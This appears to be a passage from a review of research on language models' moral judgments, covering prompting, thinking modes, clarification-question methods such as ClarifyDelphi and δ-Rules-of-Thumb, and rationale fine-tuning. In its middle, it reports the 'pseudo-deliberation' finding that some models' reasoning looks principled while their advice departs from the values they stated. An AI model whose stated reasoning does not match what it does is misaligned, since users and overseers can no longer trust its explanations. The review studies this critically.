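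A more serious problem is that the researchers chose their prompts using the same data they later used for scoring. They tested every value pair and every strategy on two of the 12 models, using the same four datasets, and kept the highest scorers. Some prompts will do well on a particular set of cases by luck, and choosing the highest scorers favours those prompts. The other ten models played no part in the choice, which reduces the bias, but they answered the same cases. The gain from simply asking for a reason is more reliable, because that prompt wasn't chosen this way.

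The wording of the strongest prompt is also uncertain. The printed first-principles template gives the model the correct label, but the paper says elsewhere that models had to work it out. They probably did, since their accuracies were only between 54% and 79%. This is most likely a copying error, because the template is nearly identical to the one for the paper's distillation experiment, which was supposed to include the label. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess the original wording.

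Finally, the scores measure only verdicts. The paper illustrates the models' reasons with selected examples and describes them as more coherent, but it doesn't systematically compare them with reasons people gave. It's therefore unclear whether a prompt that adds seven points of accuracy also brings the models' reasons closer to human ones.

### Thinking modes in newer models

Many recent models have a setting, often called thinking mode, that lets them reason at length before they answer, with no special prompt needed. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with the setting on and off: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, giving a short reason and naming the ethical framework it had used. Madur wrote the scenarios, drawing on well-known philosophical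 cases, and collected no human verdicts on them.

Thinking changed few verdicts. The majority answer flipped on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Agreement between the models also barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it.

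The moral framework a model named changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. A model might call the ladder rescue "not wrong" both times but describe its reasoning as utilitarian the first time and deontological the second. These labels are the model's own descriptions, so a different label doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning changed.

Madur looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the five models had disagreed when answering without thinking. With thinking, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This is weak evidence that thinking settles disagreements. The result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Also, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement, the models would tend to agree on some of them in a second run by chance alone. In four of the other 79 scenarios,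 where all five models had agreed, thinking led one model to disagree with the others.

Thinking made some models more consistent across scenarios that differed only in a person's nationality, race, age or similar detail. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten sets of these scenarios without thinking and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two inconsistent sets to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from just four sets across three models.

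With thinking turned on, the models also reasoned for very different lengths. Claude averaged 33 tokens, or word pieces, perhaps a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Madur chose light settings, so the results may not hold for longer reasoning, but they suggest that turning on a little thinking in a recent model rarely changes its moral verdicts.

### When advice departs from stated values

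*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studied whether reasoning helps a model act on the values it states. In each of 4,941 scenarios where someone asks for advice, the model first rated each of Schwartz's ten values as something to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising that person. It then wrote advice twice, once directly ("fast") and once after four steps of written reasoning ("slow"). A model judge identified the values in the advice and labeled each as encouraged or discouraged. The alignment score is the F1 between the model's ratings and the judge's labels.

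For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the score fell from 0.451 with fast advice to 0.422 with slow advice. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the action into line with the model's stated values. They repeated the test with four models on 500 of the scenarios:

| Model | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
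| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Random labels would score about 0.3. Prompting the models to reason first lowered the scores of three of them but raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, so the decline isn't a general effect of reasoning.

GPT-4o often discussed stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It kept security and universalism more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers may produce this pattern. They also used other model calls to check the output against the stated values, and they report larger and more reliable gains from rewriting the final advice than from correcting the reasoning.

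A lower score isn't always a failure, though. A good adviser may consider how a decision affects someone's status and decide not to mention it. The scoring treats a value missing from the advice as neutral, so leaving out a value the model had rated worth encouraging lowers the score. The model also gave its ratings without the four reasoning steps. If those steps improved its view of the case, its advice could differ from the ratings for good reason. The judge adds some error too, since its agreement with human annotators was only about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa.

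Neither 2026 study contradicts the accuracy gains that Jin and Chakraborty found, because neither compared models' verdicts with people's. Madur compared models with themselves and with one another, and Rakshit compared a model's advice with its own ratings. Suppose a model calls the ladder rescue wrong with thinking on and off, and four other models do the same. Madur's measures would show perfect stability and agreement. If the model had also rated conformity as a value to encourage, and its advice insisted on asking permission, that would count in its favour on Rakshit's measure. The model would still disagree with almost everyone about the rescue. A verdict that flips under thinking might also move toward or away from the human answer, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

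### Choosing a prompt and spotting failures

A verdict-only prompt is useful as a baseline and for sorting large numbers of clear cases when nobody will read the reasons. For most other purposes, I would start by asking for a reason before the verdict. This takes little extra effort, and it raised average accuracy on all four of Chakraborty's datasets. Recent models may gain less, since many can already reason before they answer.

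Fixed questions are worth trying when a familiar rule has to be applied to unusual facts, as in the ladder stories. It is best to choose the questions on one set of cases, test them on another, and compare them with the plain request for a reason, since questions that do no better only make the answer longer.

Naming a value system and a theory in the prompt makes most sense when the user wants to know how a case looks from that standpoint. It is a poor default for matching the judgments of people in general, because most people don't apply a theory such as care ethics to everyday cases. Describing the values of a particular person or group is a different technique, which aims only to predict their judgments.

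Paired cases can expose weak reasons in a prompted model's answers, just as they can in a dataset. If the model answers both ladder stories with "people should respect each other's property", it has given a generic principle that explains neither verdict.

A prompt that always asks about harms and benefits may lead the model to explain theft, broken promises and rudeness all in terms of harm, even where people would mention trust or respect. This failure only shows up across many cases, so comparing how often each kind of reason appears in the model's explanations and in human rationales for the same cases should reveal it.

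A researcher can test whether the verdict follows the named theory rather than the facts by trying different theories on the same story, then the same theory on both stories. A model told to apply utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being, might excuse the gutter cleaning because the neighbour loses nothing. If told to apply deontology, it might condemn the rescue because the man never asked. If the verdict changes with the theory but stays the same when a child is hanging from the window, the prompt has made the model less sensitive to context.

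## Generating the context that changes a verdict

The prompts compared so far were tested on cases that already included the decisive facts, but people who want a moral opinion often leave those facts out. Someone who asks "Was it wrong of him to take the neighbour's ladder without asking?" has not said whether a child at a window needed rescuing or whether the neighbour had earlier refused to lend the ladder, and a model cannot recover these facts by reasoning for longer.

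*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates this problem from ambiguity. An ambiguous request can mean more than one thing, while an underspecified request is clear but lacks information needed to answer it. The ladder question is underspecified. The gap is easy to miss because users rarely know which facts a model lacks, and a model can answer confidently by filling in facts that nobody gave it. If it returns "wrong" here, it has in effect assumed there was no emergency.

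A model can instead ask for the missing facts, or explain how the verdict varies with them. Either way, it has to identify the facts that would change the verdict. Two projects, run mainly by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained models to do this. ClarifyDelphi generates questions, and δ-Rules-of-Thumb generates contexts with reasons.

### Strengthening and weakening contexts

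Both projects sort contexts into strengthening and weakening ones, but they use the words differently. In ClarifyDelphi, a strengthening context supports the default verdict, whatever that verdict is. In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, it makes the action more acceptable. For an action that people normally condemn, the labels are reversed:

| Context added to "he took the ladder without asking" | ClarifyDelphi | δ-Rules-of-Thumb |
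|---|---|---|
| A child was hanging from a window | Weakening | Strengthening |
| The neighbour had already refused | Strengthening | Weakening |

The two datasets' labels match for actions that people normally approve of. For example, if the action is offering someone a cup of coffee, the context that the person is a toddler is weakening in both senses. Anyone who combines the datasets has to convert the labels first, or the model will learn some of them backwards.

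### How ClarifyDelphi learns to ask

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, started from the idea that a good question has possible answers that pull the verdict in different directions. "Who did you offer the coffee to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?" because the recipient could be a colleague or a toddler. Training turns this idea into a score:

1. A question model reads a situation and proposes a question.
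2. An answer model imagines two answers, one that supports the default verdict and one that undermines it.
3. A filter removes answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
4. Another model merges the situation, the question and each answer into a single sentence.
5. Delphi gives each sentence a probability of being "bad", "ok" or "good".
6. The question earns a reward according to how far apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities are, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward questions more likely.

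The question model first learned from human examples. For each of 6,425 situations, five crowdworkers imagined a colleague asking for advice and wrote the question they would want to ask. They rarely wrote the same question, so there is usually more than one sensible thing to ask.

To train the answer model, Pyatkin and colleagues used an existing collection of facts that support or undermine a default judgment. They prompted GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to write the question that each fact would answer. For "Your kids should be your number one priority", the question "What are your kids' ages?" can be answered with either "They are adult children" or "Your children are toddlers".

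The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = ½ Σ P_w(j) log₂ [P_w(j) / M(j)] + ½ Σ P_s(j) log₂ [P_s(j) / M(j)]

P_w is Delphi's probability distribution over the three judgments after the undermining answer, and P_s is the distribution after the supporting answer. M is the average of the two, and the sums run over the judgments j. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

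Suppose the question is "Why did he take the ladder?" and Delphi returns these invented probabilities:

| | Bad | Ok | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_w: to reach a child hanging from a window | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P_s: to clean his gutters after she refused | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| M: average | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The first sum is 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.45) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.20) + 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.35), or about 0.43. The second is about 0.38, so the reward is about 0.40. If the question were "What colour is the ladder?" and Delphi gave the same probabilities for red and blue, the reward would be 0. Before using the rewards, Pyatkin and colleagues rescaled them using their average and spread from the start of training. They also penalised the question model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

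The formula has two weaknesses. It treats the difference between "ok" and "good" the same as the difference between "ok" and "bad". A question that shifts Delphi from 90% "ok" and 10% "good" to the reverse would earn 0.53, more than the ladder question, although neither answer makes the act wrong. The formula also ignores how likely each answer is, so a question earns the same reward whether the answer that changes the verdict is common or very rare.

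### Whether people found the questions useful

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 new situations. Crowdworkers first rated whether each question was grammatical, relevant and informative, and at least 448 of the 500 questions from every system passed. The next test was harder. A worker judged the situation, then said whether they could think of an answer that would flip their judgment and one that would support it. The scores run from 0 to 1:

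| How the system chose its question | Flip | Support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Always ask a "why" question | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Write several, keep the one with the highest divergence | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Question model without reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for "both" from 0.34 to 0.44, a clear gain. But always asking "why" scored 0.37 without any reward, and even ClarifyDelphi scored below 0.5.

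The system in the third row of the table used the same divergence score, but only to choose among finished questions. By Delphi's probabilities, it did better than ClarifyDelphi, with 33% of answers flipping the judgment compared with 25%. But ClarifyDelphi got better human ratings, so choosing the question that most shifted Delphi's judgment was a poor way to find one that would shift people's. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated and that relying on them can spread its errors.

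The published examples vary in quality. For "stealing money from your parents", the model generated questions about how the person stole the money and then how much they stole, but not why, though the reason could easily matter more. Pyatkin and colleagues limited conversations to three questions because the merged sentences got worse after that. They evaluated the questions but did not compare Delphi's verdicts before and after the answers were added with people's verdicts on the full story. Better questions should bring Delphi's verdicts closer to people's, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

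### Building δ-Rules-of-Thumb

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) left out the questions and had a model write the contexts directly, each with a reason. They took their actions from the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, such as "It's dangerous to set a fire". Setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge" or "in a field of dry grass". The reason given for the dry grass is that the fire is likely to burn out of control. Contexts can also combine. Most people would accept a campfire, but probably not one in a field of dry grass.

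Rao and colleagues built the dataset in stages:

1. **Seed data.** They gave GPT-3 an action and asked for a situation that made it more ethical, or more unethical, with an explanation. This produced 212,000 contexts with reasons for 60,000 actions.
2. **Critic.** Three crowdworkers judged whether each of about 20,000 contexts had the intended effect. The researchers trained a smaller model, the critic, to predict these ratings. They kept seed contexts that scored above 0.8, which left 85,000.
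3. **First student.** They fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to write a context and a reason when given an action and a direction.
4. **Two rounds of self-distillation.** The student wrote ten candidates in each direction for new actions. The researchers removed low-scoring and duplicate contexts, then trained the student further on what remained. They repeated this with the improved student. The two rounds used 434,000 and 466,000 examples.
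5. **Final filter.** The twice-trained student wrote contexts for another 94,000 actions. The researchers added the earlier data and kept only contexts that scored above 0.96.

A model that estimates whether one sentence implies another is used to find duplicates. If two contexts imply each other, as "while camping" and "on a camping trip" roughly do, only one stays. "While camping in a field of dry grass" implies "while camping", but not the other way round, so both stay, because the more specific context may be the one that changes the verdict.

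The dataset has 115,000 actions and 578,000 pairs of contexts and reasons. The advertised total of 1.2 million entries counts each context and each reason separately. In a sample of 1,000, human raters judged 85.9% of contexts and 98.5% of reasons valid. If the rate for contexts holds across the dataset, about 81,000 contexts don't have the effect they're labeled as having. The 85.9% rate also shows that a critic score of 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that people will accept the context.

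One error, "staying up all night while in a relationship", adds a detail that makes no difference. Rao and colleagues also count it as an error that the student proposed "someone who is in a vulnerable financial situation" as a context that makes offering money less acceptable. This is debatable, because giving money to a person in need is usually kind but can also be a way of exploiting them. Whether this context makes the offer less acceptable depends on further details.

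### What improved and what didn't

Rao and colleagues then trained a final student on the finished dataset. The table compares the models from each stage, using each model's most likely output for a given action and direction. The first two columns give the share of contexts that the critic and human raters accepted, and the last gives the human score for reasons.

| Model | Contexts, critic | Contexts, people | Reasons, people |
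|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| First student | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| After round one | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| After round two | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Final student | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The final student scores 0.86 with the critic but only 0.71 with people. Some gap is unsurprising because the critic had chosen the student's training data, so the student learned to write the kind of context the critic accepts. The gap appeared when the researchers replaced GPT-3 with the first student. The critic's score rose by 0.15, while the human score fell slightly. After that, the critic's score rose by 0.18 and the human score by 0.17. The critic therefore seems to track improvements between students quite well, but it rates all of them about 0.15 too high.

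This undermines one of the paper's comparisons. The final student scored higher than GPT-4, 0.86 to 0.77, but only the critic scored GPT-4. The critic did not inflate the score of GPT-3, which had not trained on its selections, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to inflate GPT-4's. The student's lead of 0.09 is smaller than the amount by which the critic appears to inflate its own students' scores.

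Removing the critic lowered the human score for the first student's contexts only from 0.54 to 0.51. Training on the same actions in one round instead of two left the score at 0.62. The duplicate filter added variety but didn't make individual contexts more valid. After the second round, people found 5.2 valid and distinct contexts among every ten samples, compared with 4.7 without the filter. The largest rise in the human score, from 0.62 to 0.71, came with the final dataset. That dataset had both a stricter filter and more actions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

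The reasons did not improve, with GPT-3's scoring 0.93 and the final student's 0.92. The critic's input included only the action, the direction and the context, so nothing in the process selected for better reasons. Rao and colleagues focused on contexts because only about half of GPT-3's were valid, whereas a valid context usually came with a good reason. That was sensible, but although the method has been shown to produce better contexts, there is no evidence that it produces better reasoning.

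The reasons scored highly, but once a context mentions dry grass, it isn't hard to explain why a fire would be worse there. Raters judged whether the explanation supported the stated direction, which is an easier standard than whether they would have given the same reason. The student also received the direction before it wrote anything, so its reasons justify a conclusion chosen in advance, much as Haidt thought people's reasons often do.

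A context can make a lie less bad while leaving it wrong, so the direction of a context's effect doesn't determine the verdict. NormLens includes people's verdicts on each action in its setting, but anyone using δ-Rules-of-Thumb to train a model to give verdicts would need to collect them separately. Rao and colleagues say that nobody should use the dataset as moral advice, and they found signs of Western bias. For example, when they asked for a context that made a lack of free speech worse, the student model suggested a workplace for Britain, Japan and the United States but gave different answers for countries such as China and India.

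### Newer work on missing facts

No one seems to have directly repeated either process with a current model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe ClarifyDelphi as a "notable exception" in a field that rarely tests whether models recognise when they need more information. They tested this ability, among others, when they compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with people who had no training in philosophy. Each model and person listed further information that might matter to a case, and other people chose the better list.

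On 12 published scenarios, four of the six models did significantly better than the human answers. The advantage was small, and even the best model, DeepSeek V3, would win only about 55% of direct comparisons. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a notable advantage at spotting missing information, and three models, including Gemini, did worse than people at identifying the moral features already in the text. The researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario, which makes the comparison harder for the models. All six models are now old.

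These models had been told to look for missing information, and without that instruction they may not mention that anything is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answer it directly when simply asked it. Their questions were not specifically moral, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly found that models making moral choices about allocating scarce resources almost never abstained, even when the task allowed it. One version of the abstaining option read "I need more information".

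Newer training methods address this reluctance with different rewards. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, which rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate, frozen model estimates that probability with and without the reply. If the news about the child raised the probability of "not wrong" from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward before weighting would be ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Unlike ClarifyDelphi, which rewards any question whose imagined answers lead to different verdicts, CIGAsk requires a known answer, and many moral cases have no agreed answer. A dataset of people's verdicts on the full story could supply a target, but the model would then learn to ask whatever helps it predict those people's verdicts.

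ClarifyDelphi also assumes that the user can answer its questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, trained a model to ask questions that affect the result and that a user can realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Questions about moral cases also need to be ones the user can answer. The man's friend may know why he took the ladder but not whether the neighbour would have minded.

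Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used people's actual judgments instead of imagined contexts. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including stealing, euthanasia and lying to support someone. They split 101 people into six groups, gave each group a different set of 50 scenarios, and asked participants whether they blamed, supported or felt neutral about each act. Their system, COMETH, clusters scenarios in which people reacted to the same kind of act in similar ways. A language model then lists the features that distinguish each cluster, and the system learns how much weight to give each feature. In the euthanasia scenarios, for instance, explicit consent was evidence that a scenario belonged to a cluster people tended to support.

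COMETH matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same three language models answered directly. That baseline is weak, since random guessing among three options would score 33%. Direct prompting was also sensitive to wording, with Llama-3.1-8B ranging from 41% to 64%, so a better prompt might close much of the gap. The feature lists also need checking. For the scenario "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night", the list includes "armed attacker". If that refers to the stranger, the language model added the weapon. Still, a model could use weights learned from people's verdicts to choose which fact to ask about first, though each kind of act would need a new survey. Delphi's errors would affect these weights less than they affect ClarifyDelphi's reward.

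### Asking, answering conditionally or assuming

A model that has noticed the gap in the ladder question could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask | Why did he need the ladder, and had she ever said he could or couldn't borrow it? |
| Answer conditionally | It was wrong if he only wanted to clean his gutters. It wasn't if someone was in danger and he had no time to ask. |
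| Assume ordinary circumstances | Assuming there was no emergency and she hadn't agreed, it was wrong. |

Asking makes most sense when the user is likely to know the answer and plausible answers would lead to different verdicts. The second condition depends on how common those answers are, but ClarifyDelphi's reward leaves this out. If one ladder in fifty was needed for an emergency, a model that asked every time would question fifty people to change one verdict. When more is at stake, a rare exception may still be worth asking about. Some acts need no question. When Pyatkin's team collected their examples, they warned workers that they might not be able to think of an answer that would change their judgment of "Trying to poison your child".

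A conditional answer suits a user who can't reply or who wants to understand the principle. It works best with one or two deciding facts, such as danger and consent. Those facts would be hard to find in a list of every possible exception, and training on δ-Rules-of-Thumb could easily encourage such lists if a model learned to recite the dataset's contexts. An answer that assumes ordinary circumstances is shorter and will usually be right, provided the model states the assumption so that the user can correct it.

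*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to make a similar choice. The model can ask a clarifying question, cover several interpretations or answer directly, and its reward balances accuracy against the number of turns and the length of the answer. The weights for turns and length are part of the model's input, so a developer can change its behaviour without retraining it. For moral questions, someone would still have to decide how bad a wrong verdict is compared with an extra question.

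Label agreement cannot show whether a model handles this choice well, because a verdict of "wrong" gets the same score whether the model stated its assumption or didn't notice making one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research assistants, avoids this problem by sorting responses by whether they ask, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing the gap. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, has guidelines for writing its scoring criteria that cover whether a response states the assumptions it needs, avoids unwarranted ones, and identifies facts that would change the reasoning.

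## Fine-tuning on annotated and generated rationales

Adding reasons to a dataset makes it more expensive, because someone has to highlight the relevant words, write an explanation or check one that a model wrote. If the aim is better verdicts, the expense is worthwhile only if a model trained on verdicts and reasons judges new cases better than the same model trained on verdicts alone. There isn't much evidence that it does. In studies that made this comparison, adding reasons usually helped a little, sometimes made no difference and occasionally made the results worse.

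### What a fair comparison needs

A training record for the ladder emergency could take any of these forms:

| Form of record | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | None | Not wrong |
| Verdict and reason | The child could have fallen, and the neighbour would surely have agreed | Not wrong |
| Verdict and shuffled reason | Her sister had told her months ago that she could keep the book | Not wrong |

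The shuffled reason comes from a different case that people also judged "not wrong". It reads like a real reason and supports the verdict, but has nothing to do with the ladder. A fair test would fine-tune three copies of one base model on the same cases, giving each copy a different form of record, and compare their verdicts on new cases. If reasons teach a model which facts matter, the copy trained on real reasons should do best. If the copy trained on shuffled reasons does equally well, the improvement has another source, perhaps the extra training text or the practice of writing something before the verdict. Writing something first raised accuracy in the prompting experiments without any training.

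Three studies have each trained the same base model on the same cases with and without reasons: *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026), *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) and *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). None of their main experiments includes shuffled reasons. Two other projects trained models on reasons that larger models had written, but they changed several things at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

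### Training on highlighted words

Vargas and colleagues built HateBRMoralXplain from 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments on politicians' Instagram posts, half of them offensive. Two expert annotators labeled each comment with up to three moral foundations, or as non-moral, and highlighted the shortest span of text that justified each label, as the annotators of MFTCXplain had done. The two annotators agreed well on the most prominent category, with a kappa of 0.81, and less well on the third, at 0.61.

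The training method works on attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes when a model combines information across a text. It adds a second term to the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = label loss + α × attention loss

The label loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attention loss is the average squared difference between the model's attention to each word and the annotator's marking, which is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. α sets how much the highlights count. If an annotator had highlighted "the neighbour said no" in the ladder story, training would push the model's attention toward those words. Vargas and colleagues used only the first annotator's highlights for the attention loss.

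They tried the method on two small models from the BERT family: BERTimbau, trained on Portuguese text, and mBERT, trained on text in many languages. The test set was 700 comments, a tenth of the total.

| Task and model | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERTimbau | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Hate speech, mBERT | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| Moral categories, BERTimbau | 72.0% | 72.3% |
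| Moral categories, mBERT | 27.0% | 21.1% |

In the top row, the highlights led to six more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. (The paper's text gives this gain as 0.0004, but its table shows 0.0085.) In the bottom row, they led to about 40 fewer. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, which isn't true of mBERT on moral categories. Replacing mBERT with BERTimbau had a far larger effect than the highlights, adding 37 points on hate speech.

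Training on the highlights did make the models' explanations look more like the annotators'. On the hate speech task, BERTimbau's chosen words overlapped with the human highlight by more than half in 84% of comments, up from 76%. But mBERT reached 82% without training on highlights, even though its hate speech labels were barely better than chance. Choosing the same words as a person is evidently weak evidence that a model can use them.

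On moral categories, the paper reports an even larger gain for BERTimbau, from 0.725 to 0.966 on token F1, which is F1 calculated over individual words. The 0.966 conflicts with another figure in the same table, which shows that only 24% of comments had an overlap above 0.5. By the paper's definitions, the other comments can have a token F1 of at most 0.67, so the average can't be above about 0.75. The 0.966 must reflect an error or a different calculation.

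Vargas and colleagues also compared their model with an earlier one trained on highlights of hateful words in the same comments. This nearly tests whether the content of the highlights matters, but they report only explanation scores for the earlier model, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on moral highlights produces better labels than training on highlights of hateful words.

### CHARM's rationale loss

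Fu and Rizoiu built CHARM, a system that identifies which moral foundations a text expresses and whether it invokes the virtue or the vice of each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on foundation labels from four datasets, then froze the model and trained several added components on MFTCXplain alone. One component predicts which words a person would highlight, and the system gives those words more weight when classifying the text. Others use hate speech labels and a dictionary of words related to cooperation.

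For each word t, the component outputs a probability p_t that the word belongs to a human highlight. The rationale loss compares this with the annotator's marking r_t, which is 1 or 0, over all n words:

L_rat = −(1/n) Σ [r_t ln p_t + (1 − r_t) ln(1 − p_t)]

People usually highlight whole phrases, so CHARM also has a smoothness term that penalises jumps between neighbouring words:

L_smooth = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (p_t − p_{t−1})²

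Suppose a text has four words and the annotator highlighted the middle two. Word scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a smoothness penalty of (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.7²)/3 = 0.38. Scores that alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.8² + 0.8² + 0.8²)/3 = 0.64. The last column below combines the rationale loss and the smoothness penalty using CHARM's starting weights of 0.2 and 0.05, respectively.

| Word scores | Rationale loss | Smoothness penalty | Weighted sum |
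|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.14 |

The bottom row shows why the smoothness term needs a small weight. On its own, it would favour a model that gives every word the same score and so highlights nothing. Training can also change the weights, and the paper describes nothing that would stop training from shrinking them just to lower the total loss.

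Fu and Rizoiu retrained the system without the human highlights and compared the two versions. AUC in the table is the probability that a model ranks a text with a given label above one without it, averaged over labels.

| Test texts | F1 without | F1 with | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTCXplain, ten categories | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Tweets | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
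| Reddit comments | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Social Chemistry 101 rules | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes of moral violations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

F1 rose on six of the eight sets, which is the best evidence so far that highlights help with labels. But AUC, which unlike F1 doesn't depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as a "yes", rose by at most 0.01. The highlights therefore seem to have changed which side of the cut-off scores fell on more than how well the system separated "yes" texts from "no" texts. The largest gain was on the vignettes, a set of only 132 texts, where F1 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five subsets in a separate check. The paper also gives the full system's F1 on Reddit comments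 as 0.72 in one place and 0.69 in another, a gap nearly as large as the effect of the highlights.

The effect on explanations was again much larger. The average overlap with human highlights rose from 0.14 to 0.62. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the version without highlight training. CHARM's design partly guarantees the larger drop, since the system gives the highlighted words more weight when it classifies a text.

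The labels in these two studies, like those in MFTCXplain, aren't judgments of whether an act was wrong, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that highlights help a model judge the ladder story.

### ClarityEthic and competing norms

Written reasons can include facts that the story leaves out, and a model can learn to write such reasons itself. The system in *ClarityEthic* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) writes a case for each side before choosing a verdict. Its training data came from Moral Stories, where each norm has one action that follows it and one that breaks it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each norm and its two actions, and asked why one action was moral and the other immoral.

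Training had two stages:

1. **Three models learn separate jobs.** A rationale generator learns to explain why an action is moral or immoral. A norm generator learns to condense the explanation into a norm that a person wrote. A classifier learns to give a verdict from the action alone, from the action with a rationale, or from the action with a norm.
2. **The two generators train further.** They continue to practise their original tasks, and a contrastive loss pulls together the norms they write for two actions that share a norm and pushes apart the norms for unrelated actions.

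The contrastive loss for one example is

L = max(d_same − d_different + m, 0)

where d_same is the squared distance between the outputs for two actions under one norm, d_different is the squared distance to the output for an unrelated action, and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.3 and invented distances of 0.4 and 0.5, the loss is 0.2. It falls to zero once the unrelated output is at least 0.3 farther away than the related one.

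Given a new action, the classifier first judges it without a generated norm. If its confidence is above a threshold, set between 0.90 and 0.99, the system keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the generators write a norm for each side, and the system keeps the verdict in which the classifier is more confident. For the advice to take a bath only every five days to save soap, the norms are "It is good to conserve resources" and "Maintaining proper hygiene is important", and the system chooses the second. For the ladder rescue, one norm could be about saving a child and the other about asking before borrowing.

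The two sides don't always compete. The generator was trained to defend only moral actions and condemn only immoral ones, so it never learned to make the weaker case. When prompted to explain why it was moral to tell a crying baby "I hate her", it generated the reason that this goes against empathy and compassion. For a student who wrote exam notes on his hand, it generated a norm against cheating for both sides. Sun and colleagues argue that such agreement helps because it makes the verdict clearer. That may be true in obvious cases, but a system that can't argue the other side has little to weigh in hard ones.

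ClarityEthic classified 84.5% of Moral Stories actions correctly, compared with 80.6% for T5-large, the same base model fine-tuned on verdicts alone. On parts of ETHICS, the scores were 77.2% and 68.5%. No run removes the GPT-3.5 reasons and keeps the rest, so the gain could come from the reasons, the human norms, the contrastive loss or the rule for choosing between sides. The experiments on stage two are more informative:

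| Training of the generators | Similarity to human norms | Moral Stories accuracy | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
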